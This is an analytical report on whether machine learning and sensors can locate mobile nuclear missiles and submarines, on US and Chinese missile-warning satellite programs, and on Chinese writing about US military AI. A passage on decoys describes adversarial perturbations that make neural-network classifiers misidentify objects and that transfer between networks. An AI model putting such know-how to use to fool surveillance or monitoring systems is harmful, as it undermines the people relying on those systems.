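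To follow a launcher, software has to link sightings over time. It works out where the vehicle could have gone since the last image, then compares the trucks in that area by size, speed, direction and radar reflection. If there is one similar truck per square kilometer, about 140 trucks could be the launcher ten minutes after the last sighting, compared with only one or two after one minute. Frequent observation therefore matters at least as much as good matching, but even with both, software can lose a launcher that enters a long tunnel.

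Bracken's Foreign Policy Research Institute study suggests that software could also predict a missile's next two locations from its past movements. This might work well against crews that follow a routine. But their movements in peacetime exercises may be a poor guide to where they would go if they expected an attack.

Horowitz objects that knowing a launcher's position at one moment is not enough for an attack. An attacker would have to track many launchers at once across a large country, send their positions to the strike forces and then hit them, and the launchers would have moved by then. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes, while cruise missiles would need hours to reach nuclear targets inside Russia or China.

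Faster analysis removes only part of this delay. If analysts take 10 minutes to confirm a target and the missile flies for 30, the launcher could be anywhere within about 2,230 square kilometers when the missile arrives. If software cuts the analysis to one minute, the area shrinks by 40 percent to about 1,340 square kilometers, which is still far too large for a single accurate warhead to cover.

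An attacker with many nuclear weapons could bombard the whole area where a mobile launcher might be. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for one that could use multiple roads or drive off-road. The attacker could instead send new coordinates to missiles in flight. The United States has not given its nuclear missiles this ability because of concern that an opponent could interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Existing ballistic missile warheads also cannot maneuver once the missile releases them, about 10 minutes after launch.

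Armed drones or stealth aircraft close to the launchers would shorten the delay, but they would have to survive inside the opponent's airspace. Horowitz concludes that plans for simultaneous real-time tracking and striking rely heavily on uncertain technologies. This objection is strongest for a sudden attack on a country as large as China, and weaker for an attack on a small country or a long war in which the attacker already controls the air.

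### The argument that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, make the best-known case that technology is making nuclear forces less likely to survive an attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, they estimate that a US submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. Better sensors are also making forces harder to hide, and smaller arsenals give an attacker fewer targets. Lieber and Press accept that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge, but they argue that states can no longer assume their forces will survive by hiding.

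Their main example is North Korea. As Loss summarizes it, they calculate that 20 radar satellites could observe at least 90 percent of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Four drones outside its airspace and four inside could continuously observe about 97 percent of the road network.

The drones are crucial to this result. Fifty evenly spaced passes a day would leave gaps of 29 minutes, long enough for a launcher to drive about 19 kilometers. China also has about 80 times North Korea's area and much stronger air defenses. Loss adds that the model leaves out the hardest part of the work by assuming that US forces would recognize every launcher their sensors observed. They could observe 97 percent of the roads and still identify a smaller share of the launchers.

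Wartime experience supports the skeptics, although it is old. In 1991 the US-led coalition flew roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. An official survey quoted by Loss could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on sensors. Fifteen US intelligence agencies and commands prepared for a better-organized hunt in 2003, but no Scuds appeared, so the new methods went untested.

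Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States tracked submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War better than most analysts believe. They also consider the 1991 hunt for Iraqi Scud missiles a poor guide to whether modern intercontinental missiles would survive. Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control negotiator, goes further in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), arguing that widespread sensors and large-scale data analysis are making it possible to detect retaliatory forces reliably.

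Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed US radar constellation could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently. But Li also concluded that the missiles' survival in a nuclear attack was not guaranteed, because the US arsenal was so large. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, similarly treats the survival of new US Army and Marine Corps missile launchers against Chinese forces as an open question.

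Lieber and Press argue persuasively that launchers with a given level of concealment are getting easier to find. Whether launchers become more vulnerable also depends on how much their owners improve the concealment.

### Decoys and deception

RAND Corporation researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will help the side that is hiding at least as much as the side that is searching. According to *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, Geist reasons that data about an opponent may be false, so a computer needs some theory of which data are unreliable. If the opponent has planted misleading data, collecting more of it may only strengthen the mistake.

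Geist also appeals to computational complexity, the study of how quickly the computing power needed to solve a problem grows as its inputs increase. Many arrangements of launchers and decoys could produce the same sensor readings. In the worst case, combining every new reading with all the earlier ones can require computing power to grow faster than anyone can supply it. Lin notes that real situations may be easier than the worst case, and that an approximate answer may be good enough and much quicker to compute. The theory therefore rules out a guarantee of perfect knowledge but does not show that searches will fail in practice.

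A stronger argument is that the owner of the launchers knows how they work and can test disguises against its own copies of the opponent's sensors and software. The searcher cannot rehearse against countermeasures it has never observed. Another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to create a misleading picture.

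Some of the most effective ways to hide mobile missiles are simple. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary semi-trailer truck. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks. Generative AI could imitate a missile unit's radio traffic, and they think it would be fairly cheap to deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

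An opponent can also exploit weaknesses in the classifier itself. Researchers have found that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. The same changes often work on other networks, so an opponent can design them without access to the searcher's software. In 2020 a group of researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defenses against such changes. Most of this work uses digital images, though some researchers have altered real objects such as stop signs. A pattern on a launcher's roof would have to work from many angles, in changing light and against several kinds of sensor.

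Decoys can greatly increase the number of warheads an attack requires, even if the searcher knows they exist. If an attacker needs 12 warheads to cover the possible positions of one launcher on a road, 50 launchers would require 600 warheads. If each launcher also has nine decoys that the sensors cannot tell apart from it, the attacker has 500 targets and needs 6,000 warheads, more than the US stockpile of about 3,700.

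Concealment is also difficult. A convincing decoy must move, reflect radar and give off heat like a launcher, and its crew must behave like a missile crew. Software that compares many kinds of data may expose a decoy that is wrong in only one respect. Launchers that keep radio silence are harder to find but also harder to command. The advantage could therefore shift between the two sides over time, but the searcher has less opportunity to correct its mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, US engineers made 11 changes to the Patriot missile defense software because Iraqi missiles were breaking up unexpectedly in flight. An attacker trying to destroy a nuclear force would not have time to make such corrections.

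### Submarines

Seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so navies search for submerged submarines mainly by sound. Underwater microphones called hydrophones record waves, animals and passing ships as well as submarines. Software separates the recording into frequencies, where engines, pumps and propellers appear as steady tones. A classifier then compares the pattern of tones with labeled examples. Machine learning may be able to pick out a faint pattern from heavy shipping noise, but navies have few recordings of an opponent's quietest submarines to train it on. Horowitz describes Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research effort to build datasets about the ocean and to train software by trial and error to outperform people at tracking.

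Better software can increase a hydrophone's range, but quieter submarines can reduce it. In an idealized ocean where sound spreads equally in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. Software that could recognize a sound one-quarter as intense would double the detection range and quadruple the area covered. A submarine that emitted one-hundredth as much sound would cut the range to a tenth and the area to a hundredth. In the real ocean, layers of water at different temperatures bend sound and leave zones that little sound reaches.

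Other traces of a submarine are even fainter. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves 10 to 20 centimeters high, and Fetter and Sankaran think a radar satellite might detect them if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 kilometers per hour) at a depth of 100 meters would raise no detectable waves.

Magnetic sensors have short ranges because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance. A sensor 1,000 times more sensitive can therefore detect a submarine only 10 times farther away. Such a sensor would extend the range for a submarine with low magnetism from a few hundred meters to a few kilometers, if software could remove natural magnetic noise far stronger than the signal.

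These ranges are tiny compared with the open ocean. US missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometers while staying within missile range of Russia. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that scanning this area once a day with sensors that reach 5 kilometers would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones, all operating continuously. Machine learning could direct the drones toward likelier areas, but the search would still need a very large fleet.

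Chokepoints are more promising places to search. Horowitz mentions sensors in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, while Fetter and Sankaran suggest the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Such sensors are a bigger concern for China than for the United States, because Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints to reach the open Pacific. Horowitz expects that monitoring even a chokepoint would require so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI. A detection also goes out of date, though more slowly than on land. A submarine traveling at 5 knots could be anywhere within nearly 39,000 square kilometers of open water twelve hours after passing a sensor.

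To track a missile submarine, a drone would have to follow it. A small underwater drone has limited room for batteries, and the power it needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that only a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance.

The drone would also have to report what it found. It could send the report by sound, but sound travels through water at only about 1.5 kilometers per second and carries little data. To use radio, it would have to surface or release a buoy, which could break its contact with the submarine or reveal the drone's presence. The submarine could also release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys. Horowitz therefore doubts that underwater drones will make the oceans transparent enough to undermine missile submarines.

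A submarine that is noisy or has few places to go can still be found. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States at times trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine on deployment. It did so without modern machine learning, though later, quieter submarines were harder to follow. The survival of missile submarines has therefore always depended on how quiet they are relative to how well an adversary can detect them.

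### Why finding most of a force may not be enough

An attacker that wanted to prevent retaliation would have to destroy nearly every weapon. If it had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, two or three would survive on average. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying all 50 would be only about 8 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.8 percent chance of destroying each one.

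A 95 percent chance is also hard to reach because every step has to work. If the attacker finds 95 percent of the launchers, correctly identifies 95 percent of those, still knows where 90 percent of those are when its weapons arrive, and destroys 95 percent of the ones it aims at, it destroys only 77 percent of the force, leaving about 11 of the 50 launchers. Submarines at sea would add to the weapons left for retaliation.

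In practice, the outcomes for different launchers would not be independent. If the attacker's software had learned to recognize the launchers correctly, it might find almost all of them, but a new disguise might cause it to miss most of them at once. This makes both complete success and disastrous failure more likely than if the outcomes were independent, so the chance of complete success would be higher than 8 percent. The attacker could not find out which to expect without attacking.

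Loss argues that even one surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage, so a disarming strike requires much more certainty than other military operations. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defense research institute NIDS, describes a similar "optimistic" view that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. Missile defenses complicate this reasoning because they might stop a few surviving missiles. An attacker could then settle for destroying most of the force, but it would be relying on two uncertain systems instead of one.

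A government that already believed a nuclear attack was coming would apply a lower standard. Loss points out that it might consider a partly successful strike "good enough" to limit the damage, since any launcher it destroyed could not fire at its territory. Imperfect tracking could therefore appeal to a government that thought war was unavoidable, even if it was of little use to one still deciding whether to go to war.

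## What the United States and China have built

The United States relies on a few large warning satellites and plans to add hundreds of smaller ones. China is still building a system that could warn its leaders in time to fire before enemy missiles land. Public records describe both countries' satellites, radars and silos in some detail but contain little about their software. Agencies announcing satellite contracts rarely explain whether the software that rejects false tracks uses hand-written rules or machine learning.

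### Current US satellites and their replacements

In September 2026 the US Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, its original infrared warning system. The program put its first satellite into orbit in 1970 and eventually grew to 23 satellites. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the program's satellites detected Iraqi missile launches in the 1991 Gulf War, as well as forest fires and volcanic eruptions.

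The main U.S. system today is the Space Based Infrared System, which first launched in 2011. GAO counts ten satellites and sensors in it, some of them carried on satellites built for other purposes. Some are in geostationary orbit, and others follow elongated orbits that keep them over the polar regions for longer. Robert Davis, the officer in charge of the Space Force's new medium-orbit warning satellites, said in July 2025 that the existing system was "absolutely working today" against real missiles. But he also said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that it was less able to cope with hypersonic weapons and other dim targets.

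Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, or Next-Gen OPIR, is the planned replacement. According to the news site MeriTalk, it will have two geostationary satellites and two in polar orbit, all with more sensitive detectors. Lockheed Martin, which built the first satellite, claims in its press release *First Next-Gen GEO-Based Missile Warning Satellite Successfully Completes Environmental Testing* (2025) that the satellite passed its vacuum, temperature and noise tests. These tests check whether a satellite can survive launch and space, but not how well it detects missiles.

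The first launch has slipped repeatedly. Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) reported that development problems and a backlog of Space Force launches had delayed it from late 2025 to March 2026 at the earliest. The date had moved to May by the time Gizmodo's *ULA's Latest Vulcan Mishap Just Blew Up the Pentagon's 2026 Launch Schedule* reported that a problem with the Vulcan rocket might delay it again. A launch-tracking page, *USSF-57*, lists it for 2027. In October 2026, Albon described the Space Force as still preparing to field the new generation.

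The warning satellites in geostationary orbit are obvious targets because they are few and stay at fixed points in the sky. GAO gives this as one reason the Department of Defense wants many more satellites in lower orbits, where losing one would matter less. Each satellite would be no safer there, however. The department's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) on China's military describes China's current antisatellite missiles as weapons against low-orbit satellites, and adds that China probably intends to build missiles that can reach every orbit.

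### The medium-orbit constellation

The Space Force plans about 30 satellites in medium orbit, between 2,000 and 35,786 kilometers up, according to Breaking Defense's *Kratos scores $447M Space Force award for missile tracking ground system* (2026). Eight satellites in medium orbit can match the coverage of four in geostationary orbit. Millennium Space Systems, a Boeing subsidiary, is building the first 12 satellites. The Space Force dropped a second company, Raytheon, in 2024, citing technical failures, rising costs and delays.

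The first nine satellites were due to launch in late 2026, but the Space Force now expects to launch them in early 2027. BAE Systems has a $1.2 billion contract for ten more advanced satellites, with the first due in fiscal year 2029. According to Space Systems Command's *USSF's Resilient Missile Warning Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone*, BAE completed its final design review 14 months after winning the contract. Assembly and testing are to begin next year.

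The satellites will pass data to one another by laser. Davis called these links the "linchpin" of the new constellations and the risk his office watched most closely. To limit the risk, satellites in the first two generations will link only to others from the same manufacturer.

Kratos has a contract worth up to $446.8 million to build the ground control system for the medium-orbit satellites. A separate system called FORGE will handle missile warning data from these satellites and from those in geostationary and polar orbits. In mid-2025, the Space Force expected about $350 million for the ground segment in 2026. It is asking smaller companies to write FORGE in pieces, which should make it easier to add a learned classifier without rebuilding everything else. The contracts do not show that the Space Force has added one.

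### The low-orbit tracking layer

The largest US project is a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit. The Space Development Agency, now part of the Space Force, is buying them in batches called tranches. Tracking satellites carry the infrared sensors, and transport satellites relay the data. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $35 billion on the network through fiscal year 2029. Its cost assessment office estimated in 2023 that the total would reach at least $112.5 billion through 2040, partly because each satellite lasts only about five years.

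Tranche 0, a demonstration, began launching in April 2023. One of its satellites tracked a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight, but under conditions far easier than those of a real warning. An operator told the satellite in advance to record for ten minutes, and the raw data took several days to reach the ground. The satellites had launched without the software they needed to process images on board. Engineers first uploaded it in March 2025, when the satellite had been in orbit for nearly two years.

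Tranche 1 is supposed to watch continuously, detect launches without a prompt and send tracks to the ground almost immediately. Its first transport satellites launched in September 2025, a year late, and another 21 followed on October 10, 2026 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*). The tracking satellites were further behind. When GAO published its audit in January 2026, the Space Development Agency expected to start launching them in May.

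After removing seven satellites that Raytheon was to build, the agency has 158 tracking satellites on order, with 32 in Tranche 1, 54 in Tranche 2 and 72 in Tranche 3. It needs all three tranches for full capability, and Tranche 3 will not begin launching until 2029. Keeping all 158 in orbit would then mean replacing about 32 a year.

### What GAO found

GAO's main technical criticism is that the Space Development Agency overestimated how mature its equipment was. The agency stated in its documents that tracking satellites had worked in realistic conditions before it started Tranches 1 and 2. GAO found this inaccurate, because three of the companies had not demonstrated a tracking satellite in low orbit by then and a fourth was still demonstrating its design. One contractor began with flight software rated 4 on a nine-point readiness scale, meaning its parts had worked only in a laboratory,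 and missed its goal of raising the rating to 6 by the final design review.

Pentagon officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the tracking layer. The Space Development Agency replied that its Tranche 0 contractors had repeatedly shown that their software could suppress clutter for several kinds of target. These results are encouraging, but operators chose when the sensors recorded, so the demonstrations cannot show how many false tracks the software would produce over months of continuous surveillance.

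Each company's sensor also needs its own test in orbit, together with the software that suppresses clutter in its images. Testing matters even more if that software uses machine learning, because networks trained on one set of infrared images often do worse on another. With a new tranche every two years, the software could need retraining and retesting just as often.

Several companies buy their infrared sensors and clutter software from the same supplier. This lets them learn from one another's experience, but one software fault could also produce the same false track on satellites from different manufacturers. Operators might then mistake the matching tracks for independent confirmation.

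The ground system also has problems. Five satellite contractors are each delivering a separate control system, and General Dynamics has to connect them all to a central one. Its representatives compared the result to railroad tracks that did not line up. General Dynamics had also planned to reuse existing software, but it did not meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules, and the estimated cost of that work rose from $743,000 to $6.8 million. The agency had not completed its review of the ground system's readiness by October 2025, a month after the first Tranche 1 satellites went into orbit.

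By July 2025 only two of the four Tranche 0 contractors had demonstrated laser links in space with another company's satellites, and both used terminals from the same supplier. GAO also found that the agency had no overall schedule connecting the satellites, ground system and separate tranches. The agency argued that a single schedule would undermine its strategy of moving quickly and running each tranche as an independent program. But this speed has already made it harder to learn from mistakes. One contractor told GAO that companies had ordered materials for later tranches before anyone could learn from processing data on board the first satellites.

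The older U.S. satellites still provide missile warning, so these delays mainly postpone better tracking of hypersonic gliders and other dim targets. GAO made six recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed fully with five and partly with the other.

### Searching for launchers from space

US agencies publish much less about the satellites that search for mobile missiles. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, began launching a large network of small satellites in May 2024 but keeps their detailed capabilities secret. The Space Force has also been developing satellites that can detect moving vehicles. Nothing published about either effort shows how often it could find a Chinese missile launcher.

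China has reason to prepare for such a search. The Department of Defense believes that China is probably developing jammers specifically to interfere with radar satellites. A jammer could hide a launcher without disguising it as a civilian truck, although the jamming might alert the United States to activity in the area.

### China's warning satellites and radars

China launches its early-warning satellites, which the Pentagon calls Huoyan-1, under the official name Tongxun Jishu Shiyan ("communications technology test"). The Pentagon thinks that two more, probably carrying infrared sensors, went into geosynchronous orbit in 2024 and early 2025. That brought the likely total to five, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Four well-placed geostationary satellites can observe most of the world, so five might be enough for global coverage if they are all working and suitably spaced.

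The Pentagon estimates that China can detect a launch within 90 seconds and issue an alert within three to four minutes, but it does not specify whether the three to four minutes count from launch or from detection. If they count from launch, Chinese leaders would have at least 26 minutes left in a 30-minute flight, or 11 in a 15-minute flight from a submarine. On paper, this is close to the US performance in Blair's timeline.

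The Pentagon gives no estimate of how often China's warning system produces false alarms, so the system's speed alone does not show how well it works. A system can send alerts quickly because its software is good or because its threshold for sending them is low.

China also has several large ground radars that can detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometers away. The Pentagon thinks the radars can probably confirm a satellite alert in time for leaders to order a launch before the attack lands. Korda observes that, if so, China is building the same kind of two-sensor check that the United States and Russia use. Kristensen and colleagues say the system might also be meant to support a future missile defense, so its existence alone does not prove that China intends to launch on warning.

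These estimates come from a report that the Pentagon released on December 23, 2025, and mostly describe China in 2024 and early 2025. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. Kristensen and colleagues advise caution with official estimates like these because governments rarely publish the evidence behind them and may assume the worst. In 1984, for example, the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was still in the low 200s.

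### Silos and the early warning counterstrike

China's new silos are in three desert fields, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The silos are about three kilometers apart, and the fields lie beyond the range of US conventional cruise missiles. Anyone with commercial satellite images can locate the silos, so the missiles inside them depend more on early warning than those on mobile launchers, which can be hidden. The number of silos offers some protection, because an attacker that aimed two warheads at each would need 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,770 that the United States deploys.

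The Department of Defense estimates that China has probably loaded more than 100 of these silos with DF-31 missiles, very likely for an early warning counterstrike. In a December 2024 test, China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center. The department regards this as a sign that China could launch many silo-based missiles quickly, as an early warning counterstrike would require.

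Commercial satellite images have not confirmed the loading, and Korda suggests that the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted communications. The uncertainty may suit China, since an attacker that could not tell full silos from empty ones would have to target them all.

A loaded silo also may not be ready to fire a nuclear weapon. Kristensen and colleagues do not know whether the missiles have warheads, and they think missile crews would probably attach them at the silo fields. If the warheads are not already attached, even a perfect alert would come too late for those missiles. US intelligence also reported in early 2024 that some silo lids did not work properly. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, which they think concealed repairs.

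Launch orders also take time. Analysts describe a Chinese alert sequence with six stages, from everyday readiness to a formal launch order from the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces. Moving through the earlier stages in a crisis would shorten the final decision. In an April 2026 report to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, China stated that it keeps its forces at a "moderate" level of alert, raises the level under nuclear threat and strikes back after it "suffers a nuclear attack". The Pentagon describes China launching before the first incoming warhead detonates. The two accounts are compatible only if China considers incoming missiles to be an attack it has already suffered.

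### China's surveillance satellites

The Pentagon reported that China launched 67 satellites capable of surveillance or reconnaissance in 2024, bringing its total to more than 500. The same report gives a total of more than 359 for January 2024. Adding 67 to that makes only about 426, so the two totals probably use different definitions or sources. Either way, the fleet has grown quickly, and it now includes more than 100 commercial Jilin-1 imaging satellites.

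The Pentagon thinks China uses the fleet mainly to monitor US and allied forces in the Pacific, including aircraft carriers, and to guide long-range weapons toward them. This could matter in a conventional war, but it threatens the US nuclear force less than US tracking could threaten China's. The United States has no mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, its silos are at known locations, and satellites cannot reliably find its submarines at sea. Better surveillance would help China most against bombers on the ground and submarines in port.

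### Public evidence of machine learning

The table sorts the evidence by how far each use has progressed. "Fielded" means armed forces use the software in operations, and "tested" means someone has tried it on real or simulated data. "Funded" covers work that a government is paying for, whatever its results. "Proposed" covers stated plans and ambitions.

| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
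| Fielded | Project Maven, which identifies objects in drone video and satellite images | Possibly automated detection and tracking from low-orbit satellites, by an unspecified method |
| Tested | Northrop Grumman software that marks probable false missile tracks (contractor's claim); an Air Force program for recognizing missiles | University software for detecting small infrared targets and predicting missile paths |
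| Funded | Navy research on tracking submarines | Probably AI for wargames |
| Proposed | AI to support decisions at Strategic Command | AI to combine and analyze data across the armed forces |

The Pentagon started Project Maven, the clearest example of fielded machine learning, in 2017 to search drone video for vehicles and people, and later extended it to other images. Although Maven is not a nuclear warning system, it shows that US forces are willing to rely on learned classifiers for surveillance. But finding an ordinary vehicle in a war zone is much easier than finding a hidden Chinese missile launcher, and mistakes have smaller consequences.

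The most direct evidence on missile warning is Northrop Grumman's account of its software for marking false tracks. The company has a commercial interest in making its product sound advanced, and the account does not show that the Space Force adopted the software. GAO's account of the low-orbit satellites also leaves open whether missile warning uses AI, because it describes the programs that remove clutter as algorithms, a term that covers both hand-written rules and neural networks.

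General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in an October 2024 speech that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. That statement of intent leaves open which warning tasks the command wants to automate. GAO interviewed officials from Strategic Command and two other military commands about the low-orbit satellite network that would supply the data. The officials worried that the network would not give them the information or coverage they needed, and they complained that the Space Development Agency presented its decisions to them instead of consulting them.

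The evidence about China is harder to interpret because it comes mostly from the U.S. Department of Defense. The department states that China is "investing in and fielding" new technologies, including automated detection and tracking from low-orbit satellites, but does not specify which are already in use. Automated detection also does not necessarily involve machine learning, since a simple rule can flag every ship-sized bright object on a dark sea.

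China's military has broader ambitions for AI. Its main operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, calls for using AI and large-scale data analysis to find weak points in US forces and speed up commanders' decisions. The Pentagon judges that China is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its wargames. This is evidence of strong interest in military AI, but it does not establish that China uses AI to identify a nuclear attack.

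China's extensive university research on infrared detection does not show whether China uses AI in early warning, because it may never deploy the published algorithms and may use others that it has not published. The Pentagon's 2025 report omits the subject, but Korda explains that the report changed its format to concentrate on new information, so the omission does not mean that the Pentagon changed its assessment.

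### Whether a late start changed China's design

The United States has operated infrared warning satellites for more than 50 years, while China is building much of its system now that capable neural networks are available. China could therefore have designed its sensors, computers and procedures around machine learning from the start, but public evidence does not establish whether it did.

The visible parts of the Chinese system look conventional. Infrared satellites detect a launch, large radars confirm it, and a command center receives the data, much as in the older US system. Machine learning would mostly affect the software between the sensors and the command center, which is not visible in satellite photographs.

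The US system is older than China's, but engineers in both countries are now designing new sensors, onboard processors and ground software. Having to connect these to older systems and procedures may slow US engineers down, but they can also choose machine learning from the start.

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that China enlarged its force mainly because it feared that US counterforce weapons and missile defenses could prevent it from retaliating. Zhang dates the decision on the new force's scale to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Early warning addresses the same fear, so China has a reason to build the system whether or not AI processes the data.

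The United States probably has an advantage in training data. Its satellites have recorded launches, fires and other bright events for decades, and US crews have long experience in telling them apart. China's satellites have had less time to collect comparable recordings. But old US recordings may have limited use for new sensors, especially in low orbit, where the background moves through the image. The new US satellites will mostly send finished tracks to the ground, while older ones send raw images. Unless the Space Force saves enough raw images, engineers will have less material to train better classifiers and find out why the software made a mistake.

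## What each side says about the other's use of AI

Neither government can inspect the other's warning software, so analysts in each country rely on what the other's officials, researchers and companies make public. Chinese researchers write a good deal about nuclear weapons, and fear that AI will help the United States find China's missiles and decide faster whether to attack them. US officials talk mostly about conventional war, in which AI could help China find and hit American ships and aircraft. People in both countries use examples from conventional warfare to support conclusions about nuclear weapons, which makes their fears look better documented than they are.

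### The New York Times review

On November 23, 2026, the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the review, in which Chinese researchers warn that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for the missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, wrote to the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing.

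In the most specific claim, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's top research institute, wrote that the United States could shorten its nuclear decision-making from "the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". A second summary, *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026), specifies that they were describing AI combined with other technologies, but does not explain how they arrived at the figure.

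The longer times match the flight times of missiles fired at the United States from a nearby submarine and from Russia. AI could speed up the analysis, the briefing and the preparation of options, but it could not change those flight times or bring the missiles above the ground radars' horizon any sooner. A president who decided 90 seconds after launch would be relying on infrared data without radar confirmation. The president would also have little reason to hurry, because faster analysis leaves more time to think before the same deadline.

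The claim is more plausible if it refers to a US attack on Chinese launchers, where the United States would not have to decide before an incoming missile arrived. Even then, a faster decision would remove only part of the delay, because a launcher could keep moving while the US missile was in flight.

No known US program aims for a 90-second nuclear decision. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) described nuclear command and control as off-limits to the US military's experiments with AI. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want AI to speed up decisions and deliver orders securely, but insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons.

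The Academy researchers have better support for expecting AI to influence the process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that the United States will use AI first in early warning sensors and decision-support tools. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research group, similarly told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

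The Chinese studies also cover China's own uses of AI. Some examine how it could help the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, get hypersonic and ballistic missiles past an opponent's defenses. This year, two military institutes published an analysis of the danger that AI would amplify false data. Noude points out that the review documents fears and forecasts, includes no official statement from Beijing, and does not show that AI can already locate China's mobile or hidden missiles.

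### What the Chinese papers rely on

One of the most detailed Chinese arguments is by two civilian scholars in Shanghai, Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*. They argue that AI will make China's missile bases and missile submarines easier to find and destroy, and will improve US nuclear delivery systems and missile defenses. If the United States could destroy most of China's missiles and intercept many of the rest, it would have more reason to strike first.

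Ding and Jiang take nearly all their evidence about US programs from Western publications. The most relevant is a 2018 Reuters report about a secret Pentagon program that used AI to look for hidden nuclear missiles, the use that Chinese researchers fear. They also cite a 2021 Times of London report on US military experiments with predicting an opponent's moves. They say these experiments covered submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads. They also mention the University of Missouri software that searched satellite images for Chinese air defense sites, which are much easier to find than mobile launchers.

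Other examples have no clear connection to AI. Ding and Jiang mention an upgrade to the system that sends orders to US nuclear forces, but they describe modern data storage. They also mention a new warhead component that improves the timing of the explosion, but ordinary electronics can do this.

Ding and Jiang take their example of faster decisions from conventional warfare, citing a 2020 Aviation Week article about a Carnegie Mellon University team that used AI, satellites and existing networks to cut the time for a battlefield decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They use this to argue that commanders in a nuclear crisis would hand over part of their authority to machines. But a decision to fire at a battlefield target does not involve a president, a nuclear war plan or the need to rule out a false alarm. The Academy researchers' 90-second claim resembles this example, but the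 two may have different sources.

Ding and Jiang's best evidence about warning is a US system called Pathfinder. The military commands that defend North America use its machine learning to analyze data from the North Warning System, a chain of radars in the far north. Pathfinder has detected and tracked small drones, and planned upgrades would improve detection of bombers and cruise missiles, which can carry nuclear weapons. It is therefore a documented use of machine learning close to nuclear warning. However, the 15-to-30-minute timeline applies to ballistic missile launches, which Pathfinder does not detect.

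There is less independent evidence than the number of Chinese papers suggests. Many papers repeating the same few Western news reports would show that a fear is widespread, but would not add independent evidence for it. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) surveys Chinese writing on the subject, including a 2019 article by Luo Yi on AI and the risk of nuclear war and a 2025 article by Yang Nan on US military AI. Yuan cites Ding and Jiang for the fear that US surveillance could find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea. Yuan's footnote for the claim that US military AI would drive an arms race is an unfilled placeholder that reads "Chinese sources here".

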